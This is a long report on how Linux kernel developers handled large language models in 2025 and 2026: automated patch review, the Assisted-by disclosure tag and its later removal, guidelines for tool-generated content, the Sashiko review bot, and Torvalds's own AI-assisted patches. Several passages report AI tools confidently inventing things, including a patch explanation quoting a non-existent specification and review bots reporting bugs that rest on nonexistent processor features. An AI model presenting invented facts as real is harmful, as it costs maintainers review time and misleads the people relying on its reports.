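Alexei Starovoitov, who works on BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small user-supplied programs, said that about 60% of the automated reviews at Meta were good and another 20% had some good points. Fewer than 20% of the comments were false positives, he said. Jens Axboe, who had been testing LLM review on older patches, reported similar results. He had also given three human reviewers a five-line patch with a known bug, a reversed test in the code. None of them noticed it, but the LLM did.

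These results are encouraging, but they don't show how many bugs the LLMs missed, which matters most if maintainers begin to rely on the LLMs. Axboe's example is a single patch. If it was one of the older ones, its correction may have been public for years, and the model may have seen it in training. Mistaken reviews do less harm than mistaken backports, because the patch's author can answer them before any code reaches users. Starovoitov said the reviews contained good questions even when they were wrong, and that developers replied to them despite knowing they came from a bot.

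Several people worried about cost and access. Ryabitsev had found the systems far too expensive and did not want to depend on proprietary technology. Shuah Khan said most of this work was happening inside companies and not all developers would have equal access. Ts'o replied that the cost depended on the method. Giving a model the entire kernel uses a lot of tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, but a set of review rules can cut that number at least fivefold. He had used Google's Gemini with review rules that Chris Mason wrote for Claude, and got generally good results at a fairly low price. Brauner suggested that employers should pay, or that the Linux Foundation might run a review service.

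Mark Brown expected some submitters to object if they had to run their patches through proprietary tools. Axboe answered that subsystem maintainers should run the tools instead. This would spare volunteers the expense and give every submitter to a subsystem the same review, though someone would still have to pay for it.

LWN's reporter reminded the group that 20 years earlier the developers had abruptly lost access to BitKeeper, the proprietary system that stored the kernel's code. The reporter argued that AI companies would have to raise their prices at some point, and that a project that had come to depend on them would suffer. Torvalds called this a "non-argument". He said the developers did not have these tools yet, so losing them would put them back where they were. Until then, he said, they should take advantage of the industry's willingness to waste billions of dollars.

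Starovoitov's experience suggests it would not be so simple. When Meta's review system went down for three days, it "felt devastating", and he waited for it to come back because it reviewed better than he did. Torvalds expected LLMs to write kernel code eventually and said the project would then really need automated review. If the tools disappeared after that, maintainers would have more code than they do now and less practice at reviewing it.

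### The rule for coding assistants

Levin asked whether the proposed Assisted-by tag should be compulsory and whether it should cover all tools or only LLMs. Torvalds saw no need for a tag, because submitters could put the information in the patch's description. He told the group that it was over-thinking the problem and should encourage disclosure without hard rules. Ts'o pointed out that some submitters would lie anyway, while Williams thought a rule would at least show that the community valued openness. Levin added that the models would obey whatever was in the documentation, so Williams proposed a rule that every patch description should mention leprechauns. Levin ended by promising a documentation patch that would ask LLM tools to add the tag, but said he would not try to enforce it.

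Levin, in *[PATCH] README*, first put the rule in the README at the top of the kernel's source code. Corbet, who maintains the documentation, feared that such material would grow until it dominated a file meant for humans. On 23 December Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, moved the rule to a separate file, coding-assistants.rst, and left a notice in the README that LLMs must read the new file.

The file begins by requiring AI tools to follow the ordinary development process, coding style and instructions for submitting patches. All code must be compatible with version 2 of the GPL, and files need the correct licence identifiers. The next clause, the strictest, keeps Levin's summer rule on sign-offs: AI tools "MUST NOT" add them. The human submitter has four duties:

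- to review all AI-generated code
- to ensure that it meets the licensing requirements
- to add their own Signed-off-by tag
- to take full responsibility for the contribution

This goes further than the DCO, because submitters must ensure that the licensing is correct and also answer for the quality of the code.

The last part, which the current version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer contains, set the format of the disclosure tag:

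`Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`

The agent is the AI tool, and the optional entries at the end are for specialised analysis programs. Compilers, editors and other basic tools do not belong in the list. The file included this sample:

`Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`

This records that the submitter used the model Claude 3 Opus with Coccinelle and the code checker sparse. Like the list of tools that Levin proposed in the summer, it does not show how much the LLM wrote.

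The rule says contributions "should" include the tag, which is weaker than the "MUST NOT" it uses for sign-offs. But Corbet, in *[PATCH] docs*, wrote some months later that "We now require disclosure of the use of coding assistants". Levin attributed the whole text to the consensus of the summit. That is fair for the four duties but overstates the agreement on the tag, which Torvalds had thought unnecessary.

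Assistants that read the file may follow it, as Levin hoped, but someone who copies code from a chatbot may be using a model that was never given it. Corbet wrote "Nobody screamed" when he accepted the patch on 6 January 2026.

### The guidelines on tool-generated content

On the same day, Hansen, in *[PATCH] [v3] Documentation*, posted a revised version of the board's guidelines, and Stoakes resumed his objections. He wrote that LLMs were not just another tool, because they let people with little or no knowledge produce and send entire patch series. The memory-management subsystem was especially exposed because it merges patches unless a reviewer objects, so bad ones get in if more arrive than its reviewers can read.

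Hansen thought the existing rules were holding, for now, and wanted to keep them simple. Andrew Lunn, who reviews networking patches, said people without expertise had been sending him patches long before LLMs. He dismissed all but one patch from such an author and used that one to teach them. Stoakes replied that LLMs changed the size of the problem, and that in memory management nobody dismissed patches so freely. Dan Carpenter had already met the kind of submitter Hildenbrand feared. When he asked one how they knew a claim was true, the next version of the patch came with a long AI-generated explanation that quoted a non-existent specification.

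Stoakes proposed a closing paragraph stating that maintainers "will not tolerate 'slop'". Levin asked him to define the word. James Bottomley wanted the word removed because it was recent slang and did not tell the reader what to do, and Stoakes accepted a version without it. Axboe suggested telling people not to send patches they could not defend. Torvalds doubted that any wording would help, and the Linux news site Phoronix turned his remark into the headline *The AI Slop Issue Is NOT Going To Be Solved With Documentation*.

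The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* apply when a tool, rather than a person who signed off on the patch, created "a meaningful amount of content". They cover a function written by a chatbot, a file that a coding assistant generated and a person cleaned up, and a patch description that an AI tool wrote or someone translated from another language, as well as Coccinelle scripts and automatic fixes from checkers. Submitters should also mention if a tool found the bug. Spelling corrections, automatic formatting, simple code completion and mechanical changes such as renaming variables are exempt.

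These examples settle most of the cases that Levin had put to Gilbert. An automatic fix from clippy needs disclosure, while a trivial completion by Copilot does not. The corrected apostrophe is exempt as a spelling fix. The 6.15 patch is covered because an LLM wrote its code and description. One contradiction remains, which Pinchart had noticed in November. Developers often use Coccinelle for mechanical changes, so renaming a variable with it is both covered and exempt. Under the guidelines, anyone in doubt should disclose.

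Under the guidelines, submitters should name their tools, provide the prompts or a summary of a longer session, identify the affected parts and explain how they tested the result. A reviewer would learn much more from this than from the Assisted-by tag, which is not in the guidelines. But submitters may put the information in a cover letter, where someone searching the kernel's history would not find it.

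Maintainers may treat the contribution like any other, reject it outright, give it a lower priority, or ask for extra testing or a fuller explanation. They may also suggest a better prompt instead of changes to the code, or ask how the model was trained, though few submitters could answer that.

The closing paragraphs contain most of what Stoakes had asked for. Submitters should expect extra scrutiny in proportion to how much of the patch a tool generated. They must understand and be able to defend everything they send, and should not send it if they can't. If they send it anyway, maintainers are "entitled to reject your series without detailed review". Overloaded maintainers can cite this text when refusing a patch, but it does not help them work out which submitters understand their patches, particularly if an LLM is writing the replies.

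Hansen listed Stoakes among the reviewers in the final version of *Documentation*. According to the file's change log, *generated content*, the file was added to the documentation developers' copy of the kernel on 20 January 2026. Torvalds merged both documents into the mainline on 10 February (*History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*), and they became part of Linux 7.0. In his message to Torvalds, Corbet described the guidelines as policy on generative tools and coding-assistants.rst as a document "intended for consumption by generative tools", although it also contains the human submitter's four duties. The two files did not link to each other until Stoakes added links in July.

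## The rule in use and the removal of the tag, 2026

Linux 7.0 was the first release to include the rule on coding assistants. By July 2026 maintainers were arguing about whether the Assisted-by tag gave them any useful information, and at least one was deleting it from patches before accepting them.

### The July dispute

On 1 July Christian Brauner proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". In the patch, which Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* later reposted, Brauner wrote that naming the model gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Ts'o's reason for omitting the name was that some developers use unreleased models whose names they may not be able to publish. Kroah-Hartman said he did not care whether the tag named the model, but he wanted to keep the tag.

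Hildenbrand was more interested in what the LLM had done. He suggested adding a comment to each tag, with examples that ran from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Ryabitsev had taught his own coding agent to fill in something similar:

`Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`

A reviewer can see from this that the LLM helped plan the change and write the code and tests, which is more useful than knowing a model's version number.

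Brauner did not see who would enforce that much detail across the whole kernel, and he did not want to chase people about it in his own subsystems. He now preferred to drop the general rule and let maintainers who wanted attribution ask for it in their subsystem's contributor guide. If the information mattered mostly during review, he saw no reason to keep it in the commit history.

On 2 July the developer Jeff Layton posted a patch to remove the requirement. Layton wrote that many people tried to follow it but not everyone did, and that nobody had made clear what the information was for. Kroah-Hartman answered, "No, please do not do this." He said the tag was already useful for many patches in his subsystems. If he suspected that someone had left it out, he could ask, and he would hold them responsible if they lied.

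Babka said that when a maintainer asks, the submitter can deny using an LLM, and however obvious the signs are, there is no definite proof. He believed this had already happened in memory management, though for the same reason he could not be certain. The rule therefore penalised people who disclosed, so people would stop disclosing. NeilBrown had warned about this incentive in November 2025. Babka wanted to drop the tag and let maintainers give low priority to anything that looked like slop to them.

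Kroah-Hartman was right that a liar is responsible for the lie, but a maintainer can only hold them responsible by showing that they lied. Babka's proposal avoids this problem because it requires no proof. However, a maintainer who follows it will sometimes ignore an honest beginner whose writing resembles a chatbot's.

Stoakes liked the idea, but when he had ignored patches he took for slop, he had been "second-guessed enormously", which he found exhausting. He wanted total clarity that maintainers were allowed to do this. The January guidelines already let them reject a series without detailed review if its submitter could not defend it. Either his experience was older than the guidelines or the written permission had not been enough.

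Carvalho Chehab thought that tagging an LLM made no more sense than tagging a compiler or a search engine. He wanted the documentation to forbid vibe coding, by which he meant asking an AI for a patch and sending the result unchanged, with exceptions for things like typing errors. He found such patches easy to recognise by their florid descriptions, useless comments and random renaming of variables. He also suggested teaching Sashiko, an automated reviewer, to flag them, though submitters could deny vibe coding as easily when a bot flagged their patch as when a maintainer did.

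Another suggestion in Layton's thread was to put the disclosure in the cover letter or, for a single patch, in the notes that Git discards, where the submitter would have room to explain how they had used the LLM. The objection was that reviewers can spot and search for a standard tag more easily than "vague paragraphs". Someone else asked how much assistance required a tag, since the document did not distinguish between a patch generated from a single prompt and one that the submitter had carefully reviewed.

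On 22 July Corbet put Brauner's shorter tag on a branch but hesitated to merge it, because he did not think setting policy was his role. He asked the Technical Advisory Board whether it agreed. He also asked whether the change would satisfy the maintainer who was stripping the tags, a practice he said seemed to undermine the whole policy. With the tags stripped, a submitter could follow the rule and still leave no record in the kernel's history.

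### One patch in ten

By October, LWN had counted the Assisted-by tags in the development of Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test version. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of 18,533 commits, or about 10%, had the tag, not counting merges. LWN thought the real share of AI-assisted work was surely much higher. Dave Airlie guessed that roughly 90% of contributors were using LLMs.

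The gap between 10% and 90% does not show that most patches broke the rule, because a developer who uses an LLM for one patch in five still counts as a user, and someone who only asks it to explain existing code has nothing to disclose. Maintainers' reports are better evidence of evasion. Some contributors had never read the rule, while others knew about it but kept quiet, partly because they feared a backlash against people who use LLMs. Few maintainers asked contributors whether they had used one.

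In September, *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (Constantin, 2026) had pointed to the tag as a way to find out how much of an unusually large test version was due to AI. With so many tags missing, counting them could give only a minimum for AI's share.

The Maintainers Summit discussed the tag in Prague on 8 October. Corbet told the group to enforce the requirement or drop it. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit using LLMs, and he worried that a compulsory tag might scare them away from the tools. Brauner no longer saw any point in the tag. Shuah Khan still found it somewhat useful, but the group as a whole agreed that its time had passed.

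Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. The idea has some merit, because a false Not-assisted-by tag would be a lie, whereas a submitter may omit Assisted-by only because they never read the rule.

The next day, Levin, who had written the rule, posted a patch to remove the tag from the documentation. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), the patch also removed the tag from the checkpatch script. Kroah-Hartman, who in July had asked Layton not to do this, now supported it.

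### What submitters still have to disclose

Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) has a misleading headline. According to LWN's report of the summit, quoted in LPAR's critical blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026), "maintainers still want to know about how a patch was created". The group had agreed that this information need not go into the permanent history and suggested putting it in the cover letter. Levin's patch also left the guidelines on tool-generated content unchanged, so submitters should still name their tools, describe the prompts and identify the affected parts. The headline is closer to the truth about enforcement, because a submitter who discloses nothing is unlikely to be caught.

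On 16 October Linuxiac cautioned that nobody had merged the change yet. The section on the tag has since been removed from the kernel's published page on coding assistants.

Pinchart objected to the removal, arguing that the project should state its expectations of people who use AI clearly, even if some ignore them. On 13 October Torvalds told him to stop using compilers, write his submissions in assembler, and give up his text editor for commit messages. Torvalds wrote that the project would not make "stupid rules" against using tools for particular jobs. He expected people to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use.

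This argument answers someone who wants to ban AI, but Pinchart was mainly asking for disclosure. The guidelines also contain a good precedent for his position, a rule against sending patches you cannot defend. Maintainers can't enforce that rule on everyone either, but nobody proposed deleting it.

LPAR objected that when someone finds a terrible defect in the kernel, nobody will be able to tell easily whether an LLM wrote the code. This was the main argument for a permanent tag in 2025, when Rostedt wanted to be able to search for all code that a faulty model had helped write. Brauner's side answers that the tag was already failing to identify such code. A search would have found the 1,884 labelled commits in 7.3 but missed an unknown number of others, probably including those from the people whose work most needed checking. Brauner's shorter tag would have prevented Rostedt's kind of search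 anyway, because it did not name the model.

Without the tag, finding LLM-assisted patches from developers who disclosed honestly now means going through cover letters in the mailing-list archives, and those developers made mistakes too. The maintainers evidently thought this a small loss, and they were probably right, given how incomplete the tags were.

LPAR also argued that hiding which parts are machine-written would make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States, where purely AI-generated text gets no copyright. This claim is too broad, because the kernel code that people wrote in the decades before LLMs existed keeps its copyright whether or not the new patches have any.

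### Sashiko

As maintainers lost interest in labelling patches, they were getting more help with reviewing them. Sashiko is a bot that reviews patches on many of the kernel's mailing lists and reports bugs. In *Citation Needed*, a talk proposal for a developers' conference in Prague, Tabba (2026) wrote that Sashiko finds real bugs but also reports some that don't exist in difficult subsystems. For example, it may confidently report a bug that depends on a nonexistent processor feature.

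Marc Zyngier had complained on the mailing list about an agent that gets "creative about specifications". A report from such an agent is close enough to the truth that a maintainer has to spend time disproving it. Tabba, who works at Google, considered this worse than a missed bug. That is true as long as people review as carefully as they did before Sashiko, because they are then just as likely to catch the bugs it misses. If they start to rely on the bot, those bugs will reach users. Tabba proposed maintaining the bot's background material as carefully as code.

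In August Kicinski announced another approach to reviewing patches, running several leading models on each one. This removes some of the invented bugs, because different models are less likely to invent the same one. It doesn't help where the models share a misunderstanding. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, described the models as Meta's own, but Kicinski had thanked Meta for the budget and the access.

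Company money has eased the worry about cost that Ryabitsev raised in Tokyo, but it has probably increased the dependence he also feared. The people leading the work are from AI companies too. *Reviewing kernel patches with LLMs*, LWN's summary of a session at a kernel developers' summit in May that ran into a second slot later that day, lists Roman Gushchin, Chris Mason, Josef Bacik and Levin as the session's leaders. When Mason, Bacik and Gushchin (2026) proposed a series of talks for Prague in *AI-Assisted Open Source Development*, Mason was at Meta, Bacik at Anthropic and Gushchin at Google. Levin works at Nvidia.

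Some developers objected to the bot on principle. According to Posch, Torvalds defended it on the mailing list in July. He wrote that Linux was not "some kind of 'social warrior' project" and that he was not going to let it become an anti-AI one.

### Torvalds's own patches

Torvalds had started using LLMs on the kernel himself. *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug* (Prakash, 2026) reported that in August an AI helped him track down a graphics-driver bug. He had to start the machine 18 times to find the one-line fix.

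In October he published eight patches made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI* (Rudra, 2026) explained the change. The kernel keeps recently read file data in memory, in the page cache. Before copying data out of the cache, a thread (one of the tasks that a program runs at the same time) raises a counter to show that it is using that memory, and it lowers the counter afterwards. When many threads read the same data, they must all update the same counter, which slows them down.

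The patches let readers skip the counter. The kernel waits briefly before reusing memory that has left the cache, so that a reader can finish copying it safely. The drawback is that some memory sits idle for a moment.

On Torvalds's laptop, the patches raised the combined rate of eight threads reading one file from about 10 million reads per second to between 30 and 33 million. The test was close to ideal for the patches, because every thread needed the same counter and the data was already in memory. Programs that read different files, or wait for a disk, would gain much less. Torvalds had also switched off some of the processor's security protections, which probably made the improvement look larger. Each read took a thread about 0.8 microseconds before the patches and about 0.25 after. If the protections added, say, 0.2 microseconds to both, the speed-up would fall from about three times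 to little more than two. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* has a 23-fold gain in its headline, which does not match these figures and must refer to another measurement.

Torvalds disclosed more than the old tag required. In his commit message, he credits Claude Code, working under his direction, with the code, the test programs, a draft of the message and the review behind the list of known problems. He ran the measurements himself. Because the same tool wrote and reviewed the code, the list may omit problems that the tool overlooked when writing it. He put the disclosure in the commit message, although participants at the summit thought the cover letter was enough.

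His experience may not be easy to copy. In the parts of LWN's report that LPAR quoted, Torvalds said that setting up the tool to avoid bad responses took six months. He ends every session with a cleanup pass of a couple of hours, which includes checking that the comments match the code. A free account does not allow that much use. Asked whether this might shut out talented newcomers, he said the project only wants serious developers, and that being serious includes having enough resources.

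He also said it was time to make it harder for new people to contribute code, and to end the years-long effort by Kroah-Hartman and others to teach them. This would save reviewers' time now, but today's reviewers were once newcomers. Koolstra, who reviews small fixes from first-time contributors, had said in July that the point of such fixes is to get people excited enough to stay.

### More patches, fewer reviewers

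The number of patches had been rising all year. In May Torvalds wrote, as quoted in *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2* (2026), that he was seeing more than usual, "probably due to AI tooling". Two test versions later he complained about the private list for security bugs. GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) reported that AI-assisted bug hunters were swamping it, often with duplicate reports. By August he called oversized test versions the "new normal". TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reported that he attributed the number of fixes to AI tools reviewing existing code.

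So when Torvalds wrote in November that "various AI fixes" had driven much of Linux 7.4-rc2, he may have included fixes that people wrote by hand for bugs an LLM had found. He also wrote that the changes touched thousands of files mainly because of small scripted updates from Coccinelle, a tool much older than LLMs.

Kroah-Hartman was calm about the bugs. Kernel Recipes (2026), a developers' conference, summed up his September talk on LLMs as "DON'T PANIC" and added "10 bugs fixed, 1hour kernel development". The second phrase was probably a comparison with the kernel's normal pace. At the rate of Linux 7.3, developers merge more than ten commits an hour, so ten extra fixes are about an hour's work for the whole project. But that rate is an average over thousands of developers, and the work is spread unevenly among the people who review it.

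In November, Torvalds passed on a claim from Alexei Starovoitov, who had 40 commits in 7.4-rc2, that BPF fixes were now arriving faster than new bug reports. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point. He said the situation "may" be starting to improve, but advised people not to expect quick progress.

That same week Stoakes announced that he would stop reviewing patches outside the areas he maintains. He blamed the volume of "AI-generated series", in an email quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). He had been warning since 2025 that memory management would run out of reviewers' time. He told The Register, a technology news site, that he had gone from seeing AI once a week in review to seeing it daily, and then in half of everything he saw. This is one reviewer's impression, and he has no certain way to recognise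 an AI-generated patch.

His announcement is consistent with Starovoitov's good news about the shrinking backlog of bugs, because every fix is another patch that somebody has to review.
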